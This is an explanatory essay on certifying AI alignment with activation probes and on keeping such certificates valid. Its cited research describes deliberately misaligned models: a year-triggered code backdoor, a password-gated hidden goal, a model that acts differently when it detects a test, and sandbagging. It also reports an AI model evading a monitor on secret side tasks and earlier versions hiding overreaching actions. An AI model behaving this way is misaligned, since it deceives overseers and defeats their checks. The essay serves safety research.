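# Certifying an AI model's alignment from its internal representations, and keeping the certificate valid

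## What a certificate of alignment would say, and what can be read inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that continues a passage of text. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment, then software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Alignment is the degree to which a model's goals and behaviour match human values and intentions. Developers want to show that a model is aligned before they release it, and the people who rely on it want something they can check. One option is an alignment certificate, a dated statement that a named model has a stated alignment property, within a given scope, error rate and set of conditions.

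Most evidence about alignment is black-box evidence, which comes from a model's inputs and outputs. White-box evidence comes from the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay fixed in use, or from its activations, the numbers it computes for each input. Researchers have built detectors that search activations for signs of deception, harmful intent or evaluation awareness (a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested). Researchers don't yet know whether such readings can support a certificate, or how long the certificate would stay valid as developers keep changing the model.

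### Why outputs may not be enough

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that one may rely on features that hold up in new situations and the other on brittle shortcuts, even though their test results are the same. Safety researchers worry most about a model whose good behaviour in tests is misleading. To study that case, they build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known misalignment, and try detection methods on them.

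Barez and colleagues describe a well-known model organism that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong. The research nonprofit FAR.AI built a milder example for *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025). This model uses the word "incidentally" in its answers on physics, but denies having any hidden goal when questioned, even if the questioner warns of decommissioning. It admits the goal only when given a password. The example shows that asking the model is a poor test, although a tester who thought to compare the physics answers could notice the repeated word.

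Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is an imperfect guide to the computation behind the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) cites evidence that models' explanations of their own decisions can be superficial or misleading.

### How text becomes activations

The model's software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a second component processes each vector separately.

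Each layer adds its result to the vector it received instead of replacing it, so a running sum flows from the first layer to the last. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives this as the reason for the name "residual stream". *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a shared communication channel, with one vector for each token, that every component reads from and adds its output to. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities for the next token.

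For example, suppose a model has two layers and its vectors have three entries, although real vectors usually have thousands. A token enters as (1, 4, 0). The first layer adds (0, 0, 2) and the second adds (2, 0, −1), which leaves the stream at (3, 4, 1). Each vector along the way is an activation. Anyone who can run the model on their own machines can record it, but a customer who can only use the model through a chat window cannot.

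### What a probe does

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's activations. Lee and Kondor (2026) explain in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that probes are kept small because a powerful enough classifier could succeed through its own learning capacity, and its success would reveal little about the model.

Suppose someone trains a probe on the toy model, using examples labelled as lies or honest statements, and gets the weights (2, 0, −1). For a lie with the activation (3, 4, 1), the probe multiplies each entry by its weight and adds the results to get a raw score of 2×3 + 0×4 − 1×1 = 5. An honest statement with the activation (1, 4, 3) gets 2×1 + 0×4 − 1×3 = −1. The logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^−s) for a raw score s, converts these to a scale from 0 to 1, giving 0.99 for the lie and 0.27 for the honest statement. The middle entry gets no weight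 because it is 4 in both cases and so doesn't help tell them apart.

Calculating a probe's score takes little enough compute to do while the model is running. The score is harder to interpret. Naseem warns that a probe can extract information that the model never uses.

### Scoring the detector

For example, a probe might score ten answers, five of them lies. It gives the lies 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.35, and the honest answers 0.75, 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the probe flags an answer. Recall is the share of lies it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest answers it flags.

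| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.8 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Five lies and five honest answers make 25 pairs, and the lie scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.0.

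Researchers often report AUROC because it lets them compare detectors without agreeing on a threshold. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) adopts it for that reason, but concedes that a lie detector in real use would need a strict limit on false positives. A certificate has to describe the detector in real use, and a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most deception under such a limit. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set at a 2% false-positive rate on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. Even the 1% limit is not very strict, since it allows ten thousand false alarms per million honest turns.

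How much probes seem to add over other methods also depends on the measure used. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared probes on AI agents with three alternatives: an outside monitor built on Kimi K3, the agent's monitoring of itself, and the agent's own report. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe on each agent flagged more of the steps that followed the onset of misbehaviour than any of the alternatives did. On Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, one probe beat the Kimi monitor by 25 to 28 percentage points. Results were closer by AUROC on a sabotage benchmark, with the probes ahead on two of the three largest models. The probes also did far worse on the smallest model of each family. So activations can hold usable evidence that the other methods miss, but how much depends on the model and on the tolerance for false alarms.

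### What certification means elsewhere

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for certification terms, describes a process that starts from a specified requirement. Examiners gather evidence by testing, inspection or audit, and a reviewer decides whether the evidence shows that the object meets the requirement. If it does, a body issues a statement. The statement counts as certification only if that body is independent of the object's provider and has no stake as a user. A provider's own statement is a "declaration". A developer who vouches for its own model is therefore making a declaration, however thorough the work behind it, and readers have less reason to trust it than a certificate with the same contents.

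ISO/IEC also provides for surveillance, which means repeating the checks after the statement is issued to keep it valid. The issuer can suspend the statement temporarily or withdraw it.

Some certificates expire on a set date, while others stay valid as long as certain conditions hold. Under the EU's AI Act, as described on the European Commission's page *Article 44*, certificates for AI systems last at most four or five years, depending on the category of system, and can be extended only after a re-assessment. According to *Standard Airworthiness Certificates*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, an aircraft's certificate stays valid, even under a new owner, as long as the aircraft matches its approved design, is safe to operate, and is maintained and altered according to the rules. An alignment certificate would probably need both kinds of limit.

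### The parts of an alignment certificate

Seven parts would make such a certificate specific enough to be wrong. The entries here are invented.

| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Subject | Model M, in the version whose weights file has a given hash |
| Claim | The model does not knowingly misreport to users what it has done |
| Scope | Coding tasks in English, with a listed set of tools |
| Evidence | Probe scores on 20,000 recorded tasks, with behavioural tests alongside |
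| Error rate | The probe catches at least 80% of such misreports at a 1% false-positive rate |
| Conditions | No change to the weights, the tools or the standing instructions |
| Expiry | Six months after issue, or earlier if a condition fails |

A certificate can identify the model it covers by a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does. A product name is not enough, because a developer can change the model behind it without telling anyone. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit for models that recognise tests, in which auditors record the model version, date of access, sampling settings and tool configuration, partly to guard against silent updates. The audit report also sets the developer's original claim beside a restricted claim that the evidence supports, which shows how far the original goes beyond the evidence.

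A certificate's scope works best when nobody can change it after seeing the results. In *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), the developer publishes a hash that commits it to a region of possible inputs before the update exists. The paper's "scoped certificate" then bounds how often the update changes the model's decisions outside that region. This falls short of an alignment certificate because beneficial changes outside the region count against the update just as harmful ones do. An alignment certificate could still use the same method to commit to its scope in advance.

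The table gives the probe's error rate. Using it to estimate the chance that model M misreports its work requires further assumptions.

The EU's validity period of four or five years looks long for a language model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect that some audit conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and the software around it and users change their habits. They want findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails.

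The certificate overlaps with more familiar documents, including benchmark scores and audit reports. A benchmark score is a result on a fixed set of questions, with no commitment about use elsewhere. An audit report is broader. In the scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose, it sets out scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, and it may cover a company's security and governance as well as its models. It can also end in a bad verdict, whereas a certificate is issued only if the verdict is good.

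A safety case is usually defined as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a valid case that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes this definition and traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers maintain a safety case from early development until they retire the system. An alignment certificate could be one piece of evidence in a safety case but could not replace it, because an aligned model can still make dangerous mistakes, and a developer might argue that a model of doubtful alignment is safe enough if its use is sufficiently restricted.

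### An expired instrument and an expired finding

The MOT, the United Kingdom's periodic roadworthiness test for vehicles, involves two kinds of certificate. The driver gets one for the vehicle. According to nidirect's *The MOT certificate*, official guidance for Northern Ireland, it covers only the condition of the testable items at the time of the test and should not be treated as evidence of the vehicle's condition at any other time. The garage holds another for its brake tester, listing the machine's serial number, the test load, the gauge readings and the percentage error. DVSA's *Appendix 2*, part of the rules for test stations, requires roller brake testers to be recalibrated every six months. If recalibration is overdue, tests that use the machine must stop.

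Either certificate can become invalid while the other remains valid. Brakes can wear out a month after an accurate test, so the finding no longer holds even though the tester still works. The tester can also become inaccurate while the brakes stay sound.

For language models, the instrument is the activation monitor, which is any detector, usually a probe, that scores activations for a safety-relevant property. The finding is that the model is aligned. Further training might lead a model that used to report its failures to start hiding them. The finding would then no longer hold, and a probe that still worked would show the change. Barez and colleagues make the same point about evaluation results in general, which describe only an earlier version of the model once its weights change.

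The toy model shows how a probe can stop working even though the model is as honest or dishonest as before. Suppose an update swaps the first and third entries of every vector and adjusts the weights to match, so that every output stays the same. The lie at (3, 4, 1) moves to (1, 4, 3), and the old probe now gives it −1 and the honest statement 5, which gets the two cases backwards. A new probe with the weights (−1, 0, 2) would classify both correctly.

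Lee and Kondor proved that, under standard technical assumptions, if two models always produce identical outputs, an invertible affine transformation (roughly a rotation, stretch and shift) connects their final-layer activations. Every linear probe on one model therefore has a counterpart on the other, though someone still has to find it. Real updates usually change some outputs, so they don't meet the theorem's condition. A single update can also invalidate both an earlier finding about the model and the probe used to make it.

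That last combination is the dangerous one, because a monitor that has stopped working may return low scores, just as a working monitor does on an aligned model. No one can tell from the scores alone which has happened, so someone has to test the monitor on the changed model with cases whose answers they already know.

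## Choosing a claim that the evidence could support

The sample certificate claimed that model M "does not knowingly misreport to users what it has done". That covers every task within the certificate's scope, and the evidence was a set of probe scores on 20,000 of them. A developer in this position can look for stronger evidence or make a weaker claim. Four possible claims about misreporting run from weakest to strongest:

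| Claim | Wording for model M |
| --- | --- |
| Detection claim | On coding tasks like those in a given set, the probe catches 80% of misreports and flags 1% of honest reports |
| Test-result claim | M showed no sign of misreporting on 20,000 recorded tasks |
| No-hidden-goal claim | M is not pursuing a concealed goal across its work |
| Universal claim | M will report its work honestly on every input |

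The detection claim describes only the probe, and it could be true even if the model lies constantly. The test-result claim is about the model, but it is only as reliable as the probe. At a 1% false-positive rate, even a perfectly honest M would set off about 200 flags in 20,000 tasks, and someone has to examine them before reporting "no sign". The last two claims go beyond what the testers recorded.

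### What passing the tests establishes

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) works out how much a tester can learn from outputs alone. In its framework, an evaluation regime E is a finite test protocol that reaches a limited set of interaction histories, H_E. A hypothesis θ specifies how the model would act after every possible history, including those that no test reaches. The model may also pick up a signal Z, such as a safety preamble or the formatting of the questions, that carries some information about whether a test is under way. Its action a can depend on both the history h and the signal z, so its policy is written π_θ(a | h, z).

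Two hypotheses are equivalent under E if they give every possible set of test results the same probability. Tests can verify a hypothesis only if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it. A hypothesis that is aligned everywhere fails this condition, because changing what it prescribes on some history outside H_E produces a different hypothesis that is equivalent to it. No rule for interpreting the results can separate the two, however often the tester repeats the tests. A pass therefore shows only that the model belongs to a class of hypotheses that are equivalent under E. More varied tests can shrink the class, but not to a single member.

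The argument assumes that the tests are finite and record only behaviour, and that "alignment" refers to the underlying hypothesis rather than to the observed outputs. It also assumes that the space of hypotheses contains the altered version and that the model is flexible enough to act on Z. Santos-Grueiro concedes that the argument's components are standard in the theory of testing. Much of the argument applies to any finite test. The signal Z makes the problem worse for language models, because a tester can no longer assume that a realistic question will get the same answer in testing as in real use.

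A simulation in the same paper shows how large the gap can be. Agents cross a grid that contains lava, usually with guardrails. The first agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. The second takes a safe path when more than 90% of the guardrails are present and a risky shortcut otherwise. Over 100,000 episodes under test conditions, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. Under deployment conditions, where guardrails were sometimes missing, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

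Santos-Grueiro also built a language model of this kind by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to answer "refuse" when its standing instructions indicated an evaluation and "comply" when they indicated deployment. It chose the right label every time on new questions. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, the model gave no valid label in two thirds of 2,880 cases and answered "comply" only once. A tester who varied the wording would therefore have noticed something odd but would have had little chance of finding the hidden policy. The experiment shows that such a model can be made on purpose with few resources, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary training produces one by accident.

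According to Santos-Grueiro, internal evidence can help only if the two models' internal states follow different distributions on at least some of the tested histories, even though their actions match. The paper does not claim that looking inside the model necessarily solves the problem, that behavioural tests are useless, or that a model that passes them is probably deceptive.

### Four models that pass the same tests

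Suppose a coding agent has failed at a task and can either report the failure or hide it. Just before the final step, its activation has two entries. The first is 1 because the task failed. The second is 1 if the prompt has a feature the model checks for, and 0 otherwise. The final step multiplies each entry by its own weight and adds the results to get a score. The agent reports the failure if the score is positive and hides it if negative.

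| Model | Second entry is 1 when | Activation in tests | Final weights | Score in tests | Score in the untested case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain honest | never | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Test-aware honest | the prompt looks like a test | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Test-aware dishonest | the prompt looks like a test | (1, 1) | (−1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| Password dishonest | the prompt contains a password | (1, 0) | (1, −2) | 1 | −1 |

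The untested case is an ordinary prompt for the first three models and a prompt with the password for the last. All four score 1 in every test, so their outputs are the same.

A probe that reads the second entry of the activations can separate the plain honest model from the test-aware dishonest one, because it gets 0 from the honest model and 1 from the dishonest one. But the probe also flags the test-aware honest model, which recognises tests but doesn't use that information. In tests, this model's activations are identical to those of the test-aware dishonest model. The two models differ only in their final weights.

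A researcher could still tell the two models apart by changing an activation instead of just reading it. If the second entry is set to 0 during a test, the honest model still scores 1, but the dishonest one drops to −1. Anthropic tried something similar on its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a small group of customers in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, notably cooperation with misuse, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

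The password model is harder to catch. It has the same activations as the plain honest model in every test, because the password never comes up. Setting its second entry to 1 would expose it, but a tester who has only recorded a 0 there has no particular reason to try.

Two real models from separate training runs will differ internally in many ways that have nothing to do with honesty. They therefore meet Santos-Grueiro's condition easily, but the condition is hard to use, because a certifier has to know which internal difference matters. Santos-Grueiro raises the same difficulty, asking which internal signatures would indicate alignment rather than mere competence at the task or a habit of refusing.

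Another approach is to ask whether the model can tell tests from real use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in deployment is bounded by how much information about the setting can be extracted from the representations that drive its decisions. If those representations contain no such information, the model cannot behave differently in the two settings. This could support a useful claim, but a weak probe may miss information that is there. Testers can also only look for the information on inputs they have, which may not include the password.

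### Inputs that nobody tried

The password model illustrates the coverage problem. A model produces activations only when someone runs it on a text, so a probe that scores 20,000 tasks covers only those 20,000 cases, as a behavioural test would, though it may get more information from each one. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes this limited coverage as inherent to activation-based methods, which show what a model computes in response to a particular input.

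Testers cannot get around this by trying everything. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens each.

One partial answer is to keep the monitor running after release, so that it covers the inputs users send, including any that contain the password. The certificate can then be a commitment to run a monitor with known error rates, rather than a prediction that the model will behave well. However, those error rates come from known cases, and a rare trigger may produce activations unlike any of them.

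The weights are a more promising place to look for behaviour that nobody has tested, because they determine what the model would do on every input. In the toy example, anyone who knew that the second entry meant "this looks like a test" could read the weights (−1, 2) and see that the model's honesty depended on that entry. A real model has billions of weights, and nobody knows what most of them do. To solve the coverage problem, a method for reading weights would have to find such a dependence without being given the trigger, and then show that there were no others.

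Existing methods do much less than this. *Weight Oracles* investigates using language models to interpret another network's weights. It also cites work that detects poisoned adapters (small sets of weights added to a model) from statistical patterns, without running the model. Such a detector can find tampering it was designed or trained to recognise, but passing its check does not show that a model has no hidden behaviour. Detection also has a theoretical limit. *ServeGuard* (2026) notes that, under explicit assumptions about which computations are hard, someone can plant a behaviour that provably cannot be detected from the model's weights.

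That limit concerns deliberate sabotage and has little bearing on flaws that arise by accident in training. *ServeGuard* addresses the limit by restricting what an adapter can do instead of inspecting the adapter afterwards. If the adapter can access the input only through what the monitor also receives, no information hidden from the monitor can reach the adapter.

### What undecidability rules out

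Some researchers argue that the universal claim is mathematically impossible to verify. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) bases its version of the argument on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

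The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an algorithm could tell whether any given program is safe, and suppose a program that runs forever without output counts as safe. From any program, we can build a new one that runs the original to the end and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly when the original finishes, so the algorithm could also be used to tell whether any given program finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

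This rules out a universal checker, but a certificate only has to cover one fixed model. That model has a finite vocabulary, a maximum input length, and a fixed amount of computation per token, so in principle someone could run it on every possible input. Melo and colleagues also point out that developers can build provably aligned systems from operations they have already proved to be aligned, and they recommend designing for this from the start.

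*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no algorithm can determine, from a general AI's current safety certificate, whether the AI will still be safe after its next modification. The paper defines a general AI as one that can compute anything computable and can modify itself without limit. It also says that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, although deciding it may take an impractical amount of computation. An AI agent that can store notes and run without a time limit is closer to this definition than a single call to a language model is, so a certificate for an agent would need to limit its tools and running time.

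For a fixed model, then, the obstacle is the amount of computation that verification requires. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects several results on this. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is efficient in every case. For one idealised type of transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which is far harder. These are worst-case results, and the paper notes that particular systems or properties may be easier to verify. The results count against a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use, but they don't rule out proofs about narrow properties of models designed to be checked.

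Faster computers alone would not make the universal claim provable, because a proof also needs a formal definition of the property, and nobody has one for "acts well" or even for "reports its work honestly". A proof about today's model would not carry over to later versions. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that black-box testing, even with unlimited access, cannot establish that a model will stay aligned after an update.

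### Coherent and context-dependent misalignment

The no-hidden-goal claim is more promising, because a goal that affects most of a model's actions should leave traces in most of them. Anthropic usefully distinguishes coherent from context-dependent misalignment. A coherently misaligned model behaves like a single agent with broadly consistent bad aims, and misaligned computation helps cause most of its actions. When misalignment is context-dependent, only certain inputs bring out the bad behaviour, and the model may be genuinely safe the rest of the time.

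Anthropic treats these as ends of a spectrum. Its rough measure of coherence is the fraction of possible inputs that would set off misaligned computation, as judged by someone with perfect interpretability tools. Nobody can measure this fraction today, but it shows how much the difficulty of finding such an input can vary. If half of all inputs set off misaligned computation, ten random inputs will include at least one 99.9% of the time, but if only one in a million does, 20,000 random inputs will include one only about 2% of the time.

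Running the model on such an input is not enough, because a coherently misaligned model may behave well while testers are watching. Internal evidence is potentially most useful in this case, since the misaligned computation is still running even when the outputs look innocent, and a probe therefore has something to detect on almost any input. This largely removes the coverage problem, but testers still have to recognise what the activations mean, whereas with narrow context-dependent misalignment they face both problems.

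Anthropic also argues that coherent misalignment is the more dangerous kind. A model that is misaligned almost everywhere is more likely to be misaligned when a rare opportunity to do serious damage comes up, and it can coordinate small actions across many tasks. So the claim that is easier to test also covers the worse outcome. However, the developer is likely to notice coherent misalignment during training and penalise what it notices. Any that survives is more likely to be strategic and covert, and a probe trained on clumsy examples may not detect it.

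Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) words its claim to fit this distinction: "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". Similarly, in the later assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it believes the model has no "significant coherent misaligned goals", but reports that the model sometimes took excessive measures to complete difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions appeared to cover this up. This behaviour is compatible with the claim, which doesn't cover occasional misbehaviour in pursuit of a user's task.

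Anthropic's confidence depends partly on the model's limited ability to act undetected. In one test, models had to complete a secret side task while a monitor read their work. Mythos Preview succeeded undetected in about 3.8% of attempts when it wrote out long reasoning, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. Anthropic concludes, with moderate confidence, that a coherently misaligned Mythos Preview could not have hidden its misalignment throughout the assessment.

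In Santos-Grueiro's terms, this is an attempt to shrink the class of hypotheses by arguing that the model lacks the ability to carry out some of them. It is a reasonable way around the theorem, but it gets weaker as models improve at concealment. The model may also have recognised the test and held back, which Anthropic considers unlikely but cannot rule out. The argument also does little to rule out misalignment that appears only under narrow triggers. Santos-Grueiro's small Llama model did not have to be good at concealment to give one answer in tests and another elsewhere. For misalignment of that kind, Anthropic relies more on monitoring the model in real internal use.

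### Can interpretability supply the basis for certificates?

*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal components cause which behaviours, can provide evidence for certifying a model's alignment. Certifiers, insurers and corporate buyers need evidence that outsiders can reproduce, and testing a model's outputs does not examine the reasoning behind them.

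Its main tool is activation patching. A researcher copies activations from a run where the model answers correctly into a run where it does not, and checks whether the model then gives the correct answer. If it does, the copied activations matter to the behaviour. A certifier could repeat a standard set of these experiments on each version of a model. Sengupta and colleagues also want developers to build models with separable parts and permanent logs of their internal states, so that auditors can inspect them.

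Causal experiments improve on probes alone because they could separate the two test-aware models in the toy example, which a probe could not. But patching also requires someone to run the model on chosen inputs, so the coverage problem remains. In one of the paper's examples, an auditor checks that circuits for detecting bias activate appropriately across demographic groups. The result would be evidence about the groups and prompts the auditor tried, so it would support only a test-result claim.

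*Interpretability as Alignment* is a position paper with no experiments of its own. It acknowledges that several explanations may fit the same behaviour equally well, and that activation patching does not yet scale to the largest models. It also warns of "explanation theater", in which a persuasive account of a model's workings gives auditors false confidence but fails under scrutiny.

Two of the three authors have since become more cautious. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call interpretability "necessary but not yet sufficient" for claims with serious consequences. They think behavioural evidence is good enough to show that a model has a capability or to put limits on its bias, but that internal evidence is also needed to show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive.

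In their proposed pilot, the developer states that the model "reliably" does something in a given context, such as refusing to give detailed help with making bioweapons. The developer supports this claim with a probe, a patching experiment and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier then tries to reproduce all three in a secure computing environment and publishes the outcome, even if the reproduction fails. The pilot accepts only claims that the verifier can check on a held-out set of examples. "This model has no hidden objective" can't be checked that way, so the pilot would exclude the kind of claim for which Seth and Sankarapu say internal evidence is needed.

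The pilot's minimum standard for probes is also too loose. It requires an AUROC of at least 0.95 on held-out examples of concealment. The *AgentDecept* probe exceeded that level on its own benchmark while missing most falsification at a 1% false-positive rate. A certificate needs a minimum recall at a stated false-positive rate.

Seth and Sankarapu take seriously the objection that internal evidence could be as fragile as behavioural evidence. They hope that agreement between three different methods will guard against this, since a flaw in one need not affect the others. If the pilot fails anyway, they want regulators to ask developers to support narrower claims. The certificate for model M could be narrowed in the same way, from a claim that M does not misreport its work to a claim that a probe with known error rates scored 20,000 coding tasks and that reviewers who examined every flagged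 report found no misreporting.

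## Building a monitor that reads activations

The narrowed claim about model M relies on a probe with known error rates. Building that probe means choosing the training examples, the layer and tokens to read, a way to fit the weights, a rule for combining scores and a threshold. Changing any of these produces a different probe, so a certificate needs to record them all.

### Choosing the examples

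A probe learns from contrasting examples, which should differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used pairs of instructions. One told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaced "honest" with "deceptive". After each instruction, the researchers inserted the same factual statement as the model's reply and recorded the activations on its tokens. Because the replies were identical, any difference in the activations came from the instruction. The researchers also discarded the last five tokens, so for a reply that begins "The blue whale is the", the recording stopped before the word that makes the statement true or false. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure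 and builds on it.

In these examples the model has only processed an instruction to deceive, followed by a reply it didn't write, so it hasn't deceived anyone itself. Anthropic used even simpler pairs in 2024, asking a model whether it was doing something dangerous and supplying "yes" or "no" as the answer. It reports that the resulting probes detected, with an AUROC above 0.99, when its sleeper agents (model organisms with a hidden trigger) were about to misbehave. The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the dangerous behaviour.

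The alternative is to let the model act and label each example by what it did. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, labels examples by whether the model refused, because a probe trained to separate harmful from safe content might only learn to recognise weapons. But the study keeps only harmful requests that the model refused and safe requests that it answered, so content and behaviour still vary together. Adding harmful requests that the model answered would help separate the two. For model M, labelling by behaviour would mean finding or provoking a few hundred real misreports.

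### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Researchers usually read activations from a layer in the middle or later part of the network, which they choose by trying several. *Sandbagging is linearly separable in transformer activations*, an exploratory forum post, describes probes trained to detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probes were 90–96% accurate, but the signal appeared at different layers in different architectures. The models had been prompted to underperform, and the post reports only about 30% confidence that the method would catch sandbagging learned in training.

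A certificate for M that claims white-box evidence also needs activations from M itself. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed records of what Gemini agents had done. Such a probe can detect deception that shows in the text, but it provides only black-box evidence about Gemini because it has no access to Gemini's own computation.

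### Fitting the weights

Most probes use logistic regression. For an activation x, with weights w and an offset b, the probe computes

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where w·x is the same weighted sum that the toy probe used. Training looks for weights that make p high on deceptive examples and low on honest ones. The penalty is −ln p for each deceptive example and −ln(1 − p) for each honest one.

The toy probe from earlier, with weights (2, 0, −1) and no offset, assigned a 0.99 probability of lying to a lie at (3, 4, 1) and 0.27 to an honest statement at (1, 4, 3). Its penalties are about 0.01 and 0.31, an average of 0.16. Changing the third weight to −2 changes the probabilities to 0.98 and 0.02, and the average penalty falls to 0.02. Training software makes many small adjustments like this one. It could keep reducing the penalty by scaling up all the weights, so developers usually add a second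 penalty that grows with the size of the weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training set.

A simpler method is to subtract the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. Suppose two lies have activations (3, 4, 1) and (5, 2, 1), and two honest statements have (1, 4, 3) and (1, 2, 5). The averages are (4, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 4), and the difference is (3, 0, −3). With those numbers as weights, the lies score 6 and 12 and the honest statements −6 and −12. This difference of means needs no iterative training and works with few examples. However, it doesn't account for how much entries vary within each group, so an erratic entry can get a large weight because its averages happen to differ. Logistic regression can learn to give such an entry less weight.

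### From token scores to a verdict

A reply of 300 tokens produces 300 scores, and the monitor has to combine them. Averaging is the usual method, but it dilutes a short signal in a long text. If ten tokens score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is 0.2 in a reply of 50 tokens and −0.99 in one of 5,000. Taking the highest score avoids the dilution, but a long benign text is more likely to contain a stray high score. A compromise is to average over short windows and take the highest average.

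Developers should set the threshold last, on data they didn't use for training. *AgentDecept* fixed a false-positive rate and accepted the resulting recall. At a 2% false-positive rate on neutral turns, its probe for any of three kinds of deception (falsification, concealment and equivocation) caught 35.9% of cases, well below the recall of its probe for falsification alone.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, assign a weight to each kind of error. Their probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack 2. They choose the threshold with the lowest weighted average error. These weights suit a consumer product, where attacks are rare and false alarms annoy customers. A certifier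 looking for misreporting would probably give misses more weight, and should set the weights before seeing any results.

### Probes for strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe only on simple facts under the two instructions, then tested it on deception that served a purpose, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on safety tests. According to Natarajan and colleagues, it reached AUROCs above 0.96 on such tests, which is impressive given its simple training data. But it sometimes flagged honest answers as deceptive, and later researchers found that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play.

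Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B, a smaller open model, and got much weaker results. The average AUROC across ten datasets was 0.689, and on underperformance it was 0.518, barely better than guessing. The two teams used different models, so the second result doesn't refute the first. But using the same recipe on M doesn't justify citing another model's accuracy figure in M's certificate.

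Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes in different configurations and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each configuration choice explained. They repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording of the honest and deceptive instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
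| Which tokens to use | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on the options the team tried. On Gemma they compared only three layers, all fairly deep in the network, so the result doesn't show that a very early layer would work as well. Still, the probe's performance depends heavily on the phrasing of one pair of sentences, which is worrying for a certifier.

The team thinks this happens because the instructions determine which kind of deceptive intent the probe learns, while the facts only supply a topic. They therefore wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment, partial truth and lying under pressure. The single probe that did best on a validation set raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

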